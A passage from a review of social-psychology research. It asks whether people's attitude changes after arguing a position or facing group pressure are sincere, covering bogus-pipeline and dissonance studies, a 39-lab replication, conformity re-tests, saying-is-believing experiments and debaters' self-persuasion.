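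Because attitudes had not changed, Croyle and Cooper also inferred that students had blamed the recorder for their tension. The experimenter had told everyone that most people felt uneasy at first, and later remarked that the tension seemed to have gone. He made the second remark to stop students from blaming the recorder, but Croyle and Cooper thought such reassurance might have drawn attention to it.

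The students' answers in the first experiment were less private than they seem. To reduce any wish to impress the experimenter, the students put their arguments and answers into an envelope addressed to the committee. But the envelope also contained a consent form, which students in the free-choice groups had signed, so the committee could have linked their names to their arguments and opinions. A student who had just volunteered arguments for banning alcohol might have wanted the committee to think he partly meant them.

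The arousal also does not settle which theory is right, because skin responses cannot show whether a student is bothered by having contradicted himself or by what the committee will think of him. The original impression management theory made no assumptions about unpleasant tension and had not predicted these responses. By 1981, however, Tedeschi and Rosenfeld had revised it to say that people in these experiments feel embarrassed or socially anxious. Croyle and Cooper objected that this merely replaced dissonance with social anxiety, and that it was unclear how an experiment could distinguish the two.

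Croyle and Cooper describe a drug experiment by Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) that gives better evidence that arousal plays a causal role. Sixty people took a sedative, an amphetamine or a placebo before writing an essay against their own view, and all believed they had taken a placebo. Among those who felt free to refuse, the amphetamine increased attitude change and the sedative reduced it. Even people who wrote on instruction changed their attitudes if they had taken the amphetamine. This is hard to explain as cool, calculated pretence but fits the revised theory better, because a person on amphetamines might mistake the drug's effects for embarrassment and try to repair an impression that had not been damaged.

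Both sides can also explain the difference in results between reliable and unreliable machines. Impression management theorists say that people stop pretending only when the machine can catch them. Defenders of dissonance theory can reply that a machine that can expose people unnerves them more than a faulty one, so they can more easily blame it for their arousal.

An earlier experiment by Cooper, published in 1971, causes difficulties for both. Women played a problem-solving game with a partner who was supposedly either too timid or too confident about her answers. Some of the women could have exchanged this partner for another, though none did. Cooper then asked all the women to predict a machine's reading of how much they liked their partner. Those who had kept a partner they expected to be timid liked her better when she was extremely timid than when she was moderately so, even though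 extreme timidity cost the team more money. The same was true of partners they expected to be overconfident. Among women who had no choice of partner, the pattern reversed.

Dissonance theory predicts this result when people feel responsible for a bad decision. Because it appeared in answers given under a bogus pipeline, it counts against the idea that such effects are always pretence. It also counts against the idea that people always blame their discomfort on the electrodes, since the women had been wired up throughout the game. The evidence is limited because nobody in this experiment argued against her own view, and Cooper had no comparison group that gave ordinary ratings from the start.

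Researchers could separate the explanations by introducing the machine unexpectedly, after people have argued against their view and had time to change their minds. By then people should have relieved any dissonance, and it would be too late for them to attribute their discomfort to the machine. If they still reported their original views, it would be harder to believe that their attitudes had changed, although they might report those views because they thought the machine was detecting an older gut feeling.

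### The effect in 39 laboratories

The dispute depends on the assumption that people change their stated attitudes more when they freely choose to argue against them. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by repeating Croyle and Cooper's first experiment with some changes. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. After they excluded some students, such as those who had guessed the study's purpose, 3,822 remained for the main comparison.

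Most of the students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. The experimenters reminded one group that taking part was voluntary, asked if they were willing, and had them sign a form before they listed arguments for the increase. They simply told a second group to begin the same task. A third group freely suggested topics for future committees to investigate, so its members had no reason to feel inconsistent. Everyone then rated the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9.

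The reminder made students feel freer to decline. Those who received it before arguing for the increase rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who were told to begin. But it made no difference to their attitudes. Support for the increase averaged 2.60 in the free-choice group and 2.66 in the other, an effect size of −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at 0.51 and 0.81, and Croyle and Cooper's original experiment had found an effect of 2.40.

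However, students who argued for the increase reported less negative attitudes than those who wrote about something else, whether or not they had felt free to refuse.

### Replies to the replication

Critics focused on the group with little choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that its rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. If so, both groups would have changed their attitudes and comparing them would have shown nothing. Pauer and colleagues suggested that people now expect research to be voluntary even if nobody reminds them. They also reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the unwelcome policy, those who felt freer were more favourable to it.

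Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies that had reported support for dissonance theory even though their low-choice groups had felt even freer. They also noted that people with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and be less likely to change them, which would produce Pauer and colleagues' correlation even without dissonance. Still, they accepted that the choice ratings justified some scepticism about their result, and did not claim to have disproved dissonance theory.

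The older evidence also has weaknesses. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, of which only three averaged more than 50 people per condition and none had a preregistered analysis plan. Many had about ten people per condition, and by a rough calculation, an experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 0.5 about four times in five. If researchers mostly publish the experiments that succeed, the published effects will be much too large.

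The data may still show differences between groups of people. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to reanalyse the results from 18 countries to test whether the effect depends on how people define themselves and how individualistic their culture is.

### What the replication does to the older argument

The replication found no effect of choice, which is a problem for impression management as well as for the rival theory. Schlenker and colleagues had also expected people who freely argued for an unwelcome position to change their stated attitudes more than people instructed to argue for it, because those acting on instruction already have an excuse.

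The replication also suggests another explanation for Croyle and Cooper's results. They supposed that attitudes changed in their first experiment but not in their second because students in the second blamed the recorder. But in the replication, freedom of choice made no difference even though nobody was connected to a recorder. The second experiment may therefore have found the usual result, and the large change in the first, which had three groups of ten, may have been a fluke. If so, there is no effect of the recorder to explain by blame or fear of exposure.

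The studies by Gaes and his colleagues are harder to reassess because they mainly compared answers given with and without the machine. The replication suggests that writing the essay can shift attitudes even when choice makes no difference. That shift may be sincere, since listing arguments for higher fees could lead students to take those arguments more seriously. Students may also be partly trying to match what they had just sent to the committee. A bogus pipeline could help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment would need hundreds of people in each group to detect the removal of a small effect.

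Vaidis and colleagues did not record skin conductance, so their result neither supports nor undermines the claim that people become physically uneasy after freely arguing against their own view. Croyle and Cooper's evidence for this claim came from 29 students.

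## Private and delayed re-tests after group pressure

A simpler method than a fake lie detector is to ask people the same question three times: privately, then in front of others who disagree with them, and then privately again. The first answer gives a person's starting view, the second shows how far the answer shifts in front of the group, and the third shows how much of that shift remains when the group can no longer hear. The method resembles cancelling an expected audience, except that people have already given the group an answer.

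Some researchers ask a fourth time, days or weeks later. By then people may have forgotten what they said and feel less need to match it. But they may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the experiment, such as reading the news or talking to friends.

### Political opinions in front of strangers

Levitan and Verhulst (2015), in *Conformity in Groups*, used this design with students at a large public university. In their first experiment, each student answered 30 political questions on a computer and then joined three others, supposedly for a discussion. The other three were confederates working for the researchers. The experimenter said he needed everyone's opinions to choose a topic, and asked them to reply in turn with only an answer option, such as "somewhat agree". The participant always went last. The experimenter then said a discussion would not be useful after all,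 and the participant returned to the computer and answered the same questions again, mixed in with others.

The confederates agreed with some statements and disagreed with others, following a schedule that varied at random between participants. On some questions they all gave the same answer, and on others they gave slightly different answers with the same average.

The researchers excluded eight students who suspected something, leaving 46, and set aside questions on which a student already matched the group's average. On the remaining questions, students moved closer to the group 57 per cent of the time, typically covering about half the distance, and further away 7 per cent of the time. They were 9 percentage points more likely to move closer when the group was unanimous.

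The second experiment, with 95 students, covered abortion, affirmative action, gay rights and immigration, because many people have strong opinions on these issues. Half of the students faced live confederates. The others saw the same answers on a screen and believed the answers came from earlier participants, so they learned just as much about what other students thought but had less reason to fit in. Students conformed on 53 per cent of the questions with a live group and 29 per cent with the computer. Those with the strongest opinions were 26 percentage points less likely to conform than those with the weakest.

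About a week later, the researchers emailed everyone another questionnaire. Eighty of the 95 students completed it, most often after 7 days, though one reply came after 75. The table shows how often students' later private answers were closer to the group's than their first answers had been.

| Later private answers closer to the group | First experiment, same session | Second experiment, same session | Second experiment, a week or more later |
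|---|---|---|---|
| Where the student had conformed | 58% | 67% | 52% |
| Where the student had not conformed | 11% | 12% | 21% |

These percentages count answers, not how far each answer moved, so they don't measure the share of the movement that students retained. A student who moved three steps toward the group and kept one of them counts the same as a student who kept all three.

Levitan and Verhulst concluded that wanting to fit in can produce lasting private change. Their main evidence is that students who had faced a live group were 8 percentage points more likely to show lasting change in the follow-up than those who had used the computer. But they counted a later answer as lasting change only if the student had also conformed at the time, and students conformed more often with a live group. If 21 per cent of follow-up answers were closer to the group's regardless of what the student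 had said earlier, this method would give 11 per cent for the live group and 6 per cent for the computer, a gap of 5 points without any difference in private opinion.

### Movement that no group caused

People do not always answer the same question the same way. A student who is usually neutral about affirmative action might click "somewhat favour" one morning. If the group then opposes it and the student gives the usual neutral answer, both aloud and later on the computer, the researchers will record conformity followed by lasting private change. But the student's first answer was just unusual, and the group had no influence. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low answers to be followed by more typical ones.

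Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the experimenters told them that the average rating of 200 other students was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. As in earlier conformity experiments, a computer set these "group ratings" up to three points above or below the participant's own. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. The usual analysis showed highly significant conformity to the group ratings, even though the students had never seen them.

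The limits of the scale caused this. The computer cannot place a group rating three points above a 7, so it mostly pairs high first ratings with lower group ratings, and low first ratings with higher ones. Extreme ratings that drift back toward the middle therefore also drift toward the group. The apparent conformity disappeared both when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings and when they adjusted statistically for the first rating.

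Levitan and Verhulst argued that regression could not explain their results because they had varied the groups' positions at random, so students drifting toward the middle would approach some groups and move away from others. This argument holds for students who start in the middle of the scale, but not for those who start near one end. Most of the possible group positions lie toward the other end, so drifting toward the middle usually brings these students closer to the group.

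A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Levitan and Verhulst correlated each student's initial distance from the group with how far the student then moved toward it. If the groups' positions vary as much as the students' first answers and are unrelated to them, the correlation to expect without any influence is:

½ × √(1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between two private answers to the same question when nothing happens in between. If r is 0.8, regression alone would produce a correlation of 0.22. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.51 in front of the group and 0.24 in private afterwards. In the second, it was 0.34 in front of the group or computer, 0.23 in private afterwards and 0.18 in the follow-up. The 0.51 is too large for regression alone, even if r were zero, so students did adjust what they said in front of the group, but the private correlations are about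 the size that regression alone could produce.

Some of the private change was probably real, because students who took longer to reply to the follow-up showed less of it. Regression to the mean should not shrink with time, and might even grow as opinions drift. The researchers could test this better by comparing, on each question, the later private answers of students whose group had agreed with the statement and students whose group had disagreed. Students were assigned to groups at random, so regression would affect both sets equally.

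### Three days or several weeks

Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days*, controlled for regression. Chinese students rated 280 faces and, after each rating, saw what they believed was the average rating of 200 other students. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* reports that this average matched the student's own rating a quarter of the time and was otherwise one to three points higher or lower. The students rated the faces again one day, three days, seven days or three months later. The group's ratings still influenced those re-tested after one or three days, but there was no sign of influence after seven days or three months.

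Huang and colleagues concluded that the students had briefly changed their private views. Pure compliance would be an odd explanation, since nobody from the supposed group was present even at the start. Students may still have wanted the experimenter to see that their taste was normal. The three-day limit is less certain than the paper's title implies, because failing to detect an effect after seven days does not show that the effect was zero or reliably smaller than it was after three.

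This result and Levitan and Verhulst's follow-up could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Half of Levitan and Verhulst's students had spoken their answers aloud to a live group, which may have committed them to those answers, while Huang's students only saw numbers on a screen. People also have few occasions to think again about one of 280 strangers' faces, whereas they often come across abortion and immigration and may recall their latest opinion each time. If regression accounts for part of the 52 per cent in the follow-up, the real influence had faded more than that figure suggests.

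Other research counts against a general three-day limit. *The neuroscience of social conformity*, a review, mentions a study in which a brain signal associated with disagreeing with a group predicted changes in preferences several months later. An experiment could settle the matter by having people respond to both faces and political questions, aloud or silently, and re-testing them after the same delays.

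### Why being observed mattered less than expected

In 1996 Bond and Smith combined 97 studies modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers. Wood reports that they found no more agreement with the group when people answered in public than when they answered in private. If people conformed mainly to please the group, they should have conformed much less when the group could not see their answers.

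The people who answered in private probably had not really come to see the lines differently. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, therefore call anonymous answers a dubious measure of private acceptance. Some settings may have felt less private than researchers intended, as Deutsch and Gerard's partitions did. The public and private studies may also have differed in other ways, as the warning studies did. But within single experiments, both Deutsch and Gerard and Levitan and Verhulst found more conformity face to face.

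Wood offers several reasons why a social motive might affect private answers. One is that people trying to make a good impression may think about the issue in a way that changes their opinion. In an experiment by Lundgren and Prislin, people who wanted to please a discussion partner chose to read arguments that supported the partner's view and had thoughts that favoured it. They kept the resulting attitudes when they later answered in private.

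People can also be influenced by an audience they are only thinking about. Baldwin and Holmes asked women to think about two older relatives, then gave them sexually explicit material to read in a supposedly unrelated task. The women reported not liking it much, presumably because they still had their relatives' standards in mind. Finally, people may infer their private opinion from their earlier public answer, as self-perception theory predicts.

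People may resist a minority's view even when they answer in private. In 1994 Wood and colleagues combined studies in which a small minority of a group argued for an unpopular position. The minority had about the same influence on public and private answers, but more influence when researchers measured attitudes indirectly, by asking about a related issue. For instance, people who had heard a minority defend abortion might not change their answers about abortion but become more favourable to contraception.

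Wood and colleagues concluded that people resisted on the direct questions because, even in private, they would know they were siding with a deviant group. Private answers to direct questions can therefore miss some of a minority's influence. Adding related questions to a re-test may reveal more of it, because people are less likely to notice that their answers to those questions agree with the minority's.

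### Looking for private change in the brain

Zaki and colleagues hoped brain imaging would reveal opinion changes that people could not easily fake. Fourteen young men rated 180 women's faces on a seven-point scale. After most of the ratings, they saw a made-up average rating, supposedly from several hundred other men. About half an hour later, they rated the faces again in a brain scanner without seeing the averages. The researchers analysed only faces that had received similar first ratings, to control for regression to the mean.

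Ratings rose by an average of 0.10 points when the supposed peers had rated a face higher, and fell by 0.33 when they had rated it lower. Ratings of faces without a peer rating did not change. The men's nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex, two brain areas that respond to rewards, were also more active for faces that peers had supposedly rated higher than for those supposedly rated lower. Parts of the same areas responded when the men won money in a separate game.

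Zaki and colleagues argued that a man who was only pretending to agree could not produce this pattern. That makes deliberate pretence less likely, but the scans do not directly show what the men believed. The same areas might respond to remembering that a face was popular, even if the man's own taste had not changed. The experiment was also small, and with only one re-test it cannot show whether the change lasted longer than half an hour.

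In an earlier study by Berns and colleagues, adolescents changed their ratings of songs after learning how popular the songs were, but activity in the two reward areas did not change. Conformity was associated with more activity in areas that Berns and colleagues linked to anxiety about rejection. Zaki and colleagues suggest that the adolescents were merely complying, perhaps because they rated each song again within seconds of learning its popularity. If so, brain imaging can distinguish compliance from private attitude change. But the studies also differed in the participants' ages and in what they rated. Because researchers can use brain imaging to explain either result afterwards, they need to test whether they can use it to predict the result beforehand.

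Memory is in one way a better subject than taste, because researchers can check the answers. In *Following the Crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, 2011), volunteers watched a documentary in small groups. They came back alone three days later for a memory test, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Thanks for the Memories* (2011). They later saw false answers that supposedly came from the other viewers. Many adopted these errors even when their own memory had been strong and accurate. Some of the errors were temporary, and others lasted.

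Brain activity during the group pressure helped predict which errors would last. Compared with temporary errors, lasting ones followed greater activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and a closer link between its activity and that of the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. People may therefore have given the same wrong answer for different reasons, some because their memory had changed and others only to go along with the group.

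A lasting error can begin without a wish to please. In *Social Conformity in Autism*, which used a similar memory test, people without autism still gave the wrong answer in 27 per cent of cases after the researchers removed the influence of other people. The figure was 19 per cent when the false answers had come from a computer algorithm. The difference suggests that other people's answers have some extra influence, but most of the lasting errors would apparently have occurred without it. People may have treated the false answers as information, or just forgotten the film.

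### Whether privacy makes answers accurate

All of these re-tests assume that people answer more truthfully in private. But Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) found in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that anonymity can make answers less accurate, because people take less care over answers they will never have to account for. People admit to more socially inappropriate attitudes and behaviour when they are completely anonymous, and researchers had often taken this as a sign of honesty.

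Careless answers can mislead researchers in two opposite ways. If people are careless in the first private questionnaire, more of their answers will be unusual, and regression to the mean will look like conformity. If they are careless in the last one, real private change will be harder to see. Suppose people who met a liberal group and people who met a conservative group end up half a point apart in private. If a fifth of them tick boxes at random, the measured gap shrinks to 0.4 points, and a researcher might conclude that some of the change was only for show.

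According to The Psychologist, Lelkes and colleagues thought the problem they found might not arise when an interviewer meets people face to face and promises confidentiality. They were most concerned about students who fill in questionnaires to meet a course requirement, and students provided most of the evidence on delayed re-tests. Researchers could give people a reason to take care without exposing their opinions to the group, for example by using code numbers and including a few factual questions whose answers the researchers can check.

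Carelessness is one of several things that can affect a re-test. Each comparison below addresses a different explanation for the results other than lasting private change.

| Alternative explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | People who answer twice without learning the group's view, or people with similar first answers who met opposing groups |
| News or conversations between the tests | People who never met the group and answer again after the same delay |
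| Treating the group's view as evidence | People who learn the same views from a screen |
| Wanting to match what one said aloud | People who hear the group but do not state a view themselves |
| Wanting to match an earlier questionnaire | People who skip the immediate re-test and answer only after the delay |
| Wanting to look consistent to the experimenter | People who answer the later questions in an apparently unrelated survey run by someone else |
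| Carelessness in private | People who answer confidentially but not anonymously |

The comparison with a screen helps to show why people changed their opinions, but it does not make the change any less real, because treating others' views as evidence is one way of changing one's mind. Similarly, in the two comparisons that concern consistency with earlier answers, someone who keeps an opinion because they once said it aloud may by now sincerely hold it.

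## Experiments on coming to believe what one has told an audience

Suppose a professor knows that a colleague likes a new graduate student. When the colleague asks about the student, she wants to be agreeable, so she describes his behaviour in class as a little warmer than it seemed to her. If she later remembers him as warmer, managing an impression has changed her private view. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) uses a similar example to introduce experiments on people who come to believe what they have said.

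In a case like hers, impression management causes private change, so the two are not competing explanations. A private answer that matches an earlier public one could mean that the person was sincere all along, or that they came to believe a position they had at first only pretended to hold. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know what the person would have thought without the audience, so most of the experiments below randomly assign the audience or the position.

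### Describing someone to a listener who likes or dislikes him

In 1978 Higgins and Rholes asked people to read a short essay about a man and then describe him to a listener. The essay was deliberately ambiguous. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) give a sample in which Michael finishes whatever he decides to do, however hard it is, and rarely changes his mind even when he should, so a reader could call him persistent or stubborn. Participants believed that the listener knew the man and would try to identify him from their description. Some were told that the listener liked him, and others that the listener disliked him.

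After reading an essay about a man, people described him more favourably when their listener liked him. Their later memories of the essay leaned the same way as their descriptions, even when they were first asked to recall it two weeks afterwards. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. People who expected to write a description but never wrote one did not show the bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it.

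Echterhoff and colleagues repeated the procedure with 65 students at the University of Cologne. The listener, Armin, supposedly had to pick Michael out from 30 other people. Ten minutes after the students had written their descriptions, the experimenter told some that Armin had succeeded and others that he had failed. The students then tried to write down the original essay word for word. Two coders who did not know which group a student was in rated the tone of each text from −5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive).

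A second experiment, with 66 students, gave no feedback. Armin was a fellow student for some participants and a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school for others. The table shows how much more positive the texts were when Armin liked Michael than when he disliked him.

| What students knew about Armin | Gap in descriptions | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| He identified Michael | 1.86 (both feedback groups together) | 1.47 |
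| He failed to identify Michael | 1.86 (both feedback groups together) | 0.16 |
| He was a fellow student | 3.21 | 1.73 |
| He was a trainee hairdresser | 2.24 | 0.46 |

The recall gaps of 1.47 and 1.73 are large (d of about 1.2 in each case), while the other two are not statistically reliable. Students adjusted their descriptions for the hairdresser too, but what they later recalled mostly did not shift to match.

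### Trusting the listener

Echterhoff and colleagues think people remember their own version when they feel they share it with someone whose judgment they can rely on. In the second experiment, students trusted the fellow student's judgment of people somewhat more than the hairdresser's (about 4.5 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), and those who trusted Armin more had more biased memories. The test of whether trust explained the difference between the two listeners fell just short of statistical significance. Students also rated their trust after writing their descriptions, so agreeing with Armin may have made some of them trust him more.

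Another possible reason for the difference is that students wrote milder descriptions for a hairdresser who disliked Michael (−0.65) than for a fellow student who disliked him (−1.62), and a milder description would change memory less. This difference in mildness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the recall gap was also smaller as a share of the gap in descriptions for the hairdresser (about 21 per cent) than for the fellow student (about 54 per cent).

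Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) call the experience of agreeing with someone in this way a shared reality. People must feel that they and the other person have the same inner view of something, beyond behaving alike, and must have reached that view for a suitable motive. Higgins and colleagues now prefer to call the effect "sharing-is-believing". Pinelli and colleagues (2022) call a shared reality the necessary condition for the memory bias, but note that the usual experiments do not measure it directly.

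If they are right, adjusting a description purely out of politeness should not change the speaker's own view. Echterhoff and colleagues give the example of a white American who speaks well of someone to a Black listener in order to seem unprejudiced, without relying on the listener's opinion. But in a 2002 experiment, Todorov openly instructed some participants to match their description to the audience's attitude, which gave them an obvious reason for its tone. Their impressions of the person showed no bias, but their memories still did. People may therefore be able to correct an opinion when they know why they said something, yet still misremember the evidence for it.

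The effect also occurs with larger audiences. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, found that people adjusted their messages to an audience when they saw it as a real group and trusted its judgment, and that their own impressions then moved toward the audience's view.

*The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) replicated the bias in both descriptions and memories in China. Descriptions and memories deviated more online when the audience disliked the person, but more face to face when the audience liked the person. This pattern suggests that people were generally more negative online, not that an online audience had more influence overall. The paper also notes that most experiments use written messages to a listener who does not exist, so they leave out the listener's reactions during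 a conversation.

An important limitation of these experiments is that participants had no opinion of Michael beforehand. A student who expects to meet a conservative may have opposed the death penalty for years, and would then have other memories to draw on besides one tactful conversation.

### Describing oneself in public

In 1992 the psychologist Dianne Tice reported three studies in which people portrayed themselves in a particular way and later rated what they were really like. In the first two, the same behaviour changed people's self-ratings more when they performed it publicly than when they performed it privately. Tice also recorded how far people sat from an accomplice and whether they spoke to him or her, and found that their behaviour had changed too, even though they did not know that anyone was observing them.

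How people behaved when unobserved makes it harder to argue that they were only keeping up an act. So does the finding that the portrayal had the most effect on people high in self-monitoring, who habitually adjust their behaviour to the company they are in. If the portrayal had been only an act, these people should have been the least likely to be affected by it in private.

In her third study, Tice varied the circumstances of a public portrayal. Three of them increased its effect on self-ratings:

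- People chose freely to give the portrayal.
- They drew on episodes from their own past and did not follow a script.
- They expected to meet the audience again.

The last result can be explained in more than one way. Someone who expects to see the audience again has a practical reason to become the person she described, but she also has a reason to make her later ratings match what she told them, even if she has not changed.

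*The Impact of Self-Presentations on Self-Appraisals and Behavior* describes similar experiments. People who had presented themselves as sociable to an interviewer later rated themselves as more sociable than people who had not. They also spoke sooner, more often and for longer with someone new in a different situation, and recalled more experiences in which they had been sociable. In two further experiments, publicly committing to the identity was crucial to these changes, and privately reflecting on oneself was not enough to produce them.

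In another experiment, 51 undergraduates each recorded two opposite portrayals of themselves on video, knowing that an audience would later watch only one. The portrayal meant for the audience had more influence on how they saw themselves. The change was related to the feedback they expected and to how identifiable they had felt while recording that portrayal. Because every student recorded both, they had equal behaviour to learn from in each direction, and the only difference was that an audience would watch one of the recordings.

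One explanation is reflected appraisal, the idea that people see themselves partly as they think others see them (Wallace and Tice, *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*). A woman who has told an interviewer that she is sociable can now imagine someone who thinks of her as sociable. Participants in these experiments did not need to believe the portrayal at first for this to happen. However, a change that is still present when a person moves to another room may be gone in a week. Higgins and Rholes's two-week memory test is better evidence that such changes can last.

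### Debaters assigned to a side

Organisers of debating competitions assign sides at random, so what debaters argue does not depend on what they believed beforehand. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this feature to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in person and two online. After hearing the motion, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, and then debated for about an hour in front of experienced adjudicators. They had good reason to sound convinced, although everyone present knew that their positions had been assigned at random.

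Debaters answered questions before the tournament, again after preparing for each debate, and again when it ended. The researchers measured three things:

- Factual beliefs: how likely debaters thought it was that certain statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people interviewed in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, a group of countries without border checks between them. The side arguing against free movement would find this convenient.
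- Confidence: how likely they thought it was that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. The question left out their own debate so that it would not measure confidence in their own skill.
- Attitudes: how they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing from nine options.

Debaters could win money for accurate answers to the first two questions, and the researchers really made some of the donations. Before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. The table shows the gaps that later opened between the two sides, with rough 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

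| Measure | Gap after preparing | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 (5.1 to 9.2) | 5.1 (2.6 to 7.5) |
| Confidence (percentage points) | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.8) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.5), online only |
| Attitudes (steps between donation options) | 0.10 (−0.09 to 0.29) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) |

None of the three gaps changed reliably during the debate, even though the debaters spent an hour hearing the other side, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. In the online competitions, the researchers also asked about all the motions again on the second day. The gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent as large as straight after the debates, even though the debaters had by then finished with most of the motions and had nothing to gain from believing in their old positions. That is a much larger share than remained in the experiments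 that cancelled an expected message.

But the shifts were small. After preparation, the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average gap across all three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Debaters with more experience shifted about half as much on factual beliefs as those with less, but no less on confidence. The gap in attitudes, the measure closest to what psychologists usually mean by a private attitude, was not reliable before the debate. Debaters' political leanings predicted their donations almost four times as strongly as their assigned side did. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that hurried online participants paid little attention to the charity question, because the gap before the debate was larger in the in-person competitions (0.28 steps).

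### Staying consistent, and betting on the answer

Consistency with earlier statements cannot easily explain the difference between the student and the hairdresser in the Cologne experiment, though a sceptic could use it to explain people's later answers in all these experiments. Students in both groups had written a description for the same experimenter, and 64 of the 66 assumed that Armin had identified Michael from it, so both groups had a reason to stand by what they had written.

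Schwardmann and colleagues asked different factual questions before and after each debate, so that debaters could not simply match their earlier answers. On the second day they repeated the questions from the start of the tournament, which debaters had answered before they knew their side. Debaters trying to be consistent would have returned to those first answers, and this would have narrowed the gap between the two sides. The confidence question is more open to this problem, because debaters answered the same question about a motion before and after debating it.

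Two findings count against another possible explanation, that debaters were unwilling to admit defeat to the researchers. The share of arguments that they credited to their own side fell from 57.0 to 54.5 per cent during the online debates, which people trying to look unbeaten would have had little reason to concede. Only 19 per cent guessed roughly what the study was about, and leaving them out did not make the effect smaller.

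Paying for accuracy seems to be the most direct answer to the sceptic, but it matters how much an untruthful answer would have cost. A debater's chance of winning the prize was:

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r ÷ 100)²

Here r is the stated probability, from 0 to 100, and R is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater privately thinks a statement is 60 per cent likely to be true. If she says 60, she expects to win the prize 76 per cent of the time. If she says 80, that falls to 72 per cent. The drop is always the square of the exaggeration, with both written as fractions, so she has the best chance of winning if she states her real belief, but small exaggerations barely reduce it.

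The 7.2-point gap between the sides means that each side moved by about 3.6 points on average. If every debater had deliberately exaggerated by that much, each would have lowered their chance of winning the prize by about 0.13 percentage points, worth roughly 4 cents when the prize was 30 euros, which would hardly have deterred them. The money would have mattered more if a few debaters accounted for the whole gap. A debater who exaggerated by 36 points would have lowered their chance by 13 percentage points, worth about 6.50 euros when the prize was 50 euros. These figures assume that the researchers would pay for the answer in question, but they paid for only one or two answers, picked at random.

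The researchers raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros for some questions. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, which could be due to chance. Neither comparison is precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect of the money.

So the payments mainly provide evidence against large, deliberate distortions by a minority. Like the bogus pipeline, they don't remove self-deception, which is an advantage when researchers want to know what people believe. Nobody paid the Cologne students for accurate recall, and offering them a prize would be a simple way to test whether they could still remember Michael more fairly if they tried.

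### How saying something could change what people believe

Psychologists have proposed at least three mechanisms by which people may come to believe what they have told an audience. People who are about to argue for a position may search mainly for reasons that support it, and then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. They may also infer their opinion from what they have said, as Bem's self-perception theory holds. Or their own message may replace or alter their memory of the original information.

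The debaters' results fit a biased search best. The gaps appeared after debaters had prepared but before anyone had spoken. On average, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Statistically, this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs, 44 per cent in confidence and 58 per cent in attitudes. But the shift could also have caused the imbalance, as with the thoughts in the 1989 accountability experiment.

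The gaps survived a debate in which people heard opposing arguments, but this is consistent with the mechanism because the debate made people's lists of arguments only slightly more balanced. The excess over an even split fell by about a third, from 7.0 to 4.5 percentage points. If the imbalance explained 44 per cent of the confidence gap, that gap should have shrunk by only about a point, which was too little for the researchers to detect.

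Timing also matters in bargaining experiments. In a fictitious trial that Babcock and colleagues ran in 1995, negotiators who learned which side they represented before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than those who learned it afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues put the effect at 1.09 standard deviations, and at 0.65 in a later replication. As in Tetlock's timing experiments, the difference must have arisen while people read. Tice found that people changed more when they drew on their own past than when they followed a script, which also fits a biased search.

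Self-perception theory does not easily explain why the debaters' beliefs shifted before they had said anything in the debate. They also knew that their side had been assigned by chance, so they had no reason to infer their own opinions from their speeches. The theory better explains Tice's result on free choice, since people learn more about themselves from what they do willingly. It also explains why Todorov's explicit instruction removed the bias in impressions. In its simplest form, however, it does not explain why identical behaviour had more effect in public.

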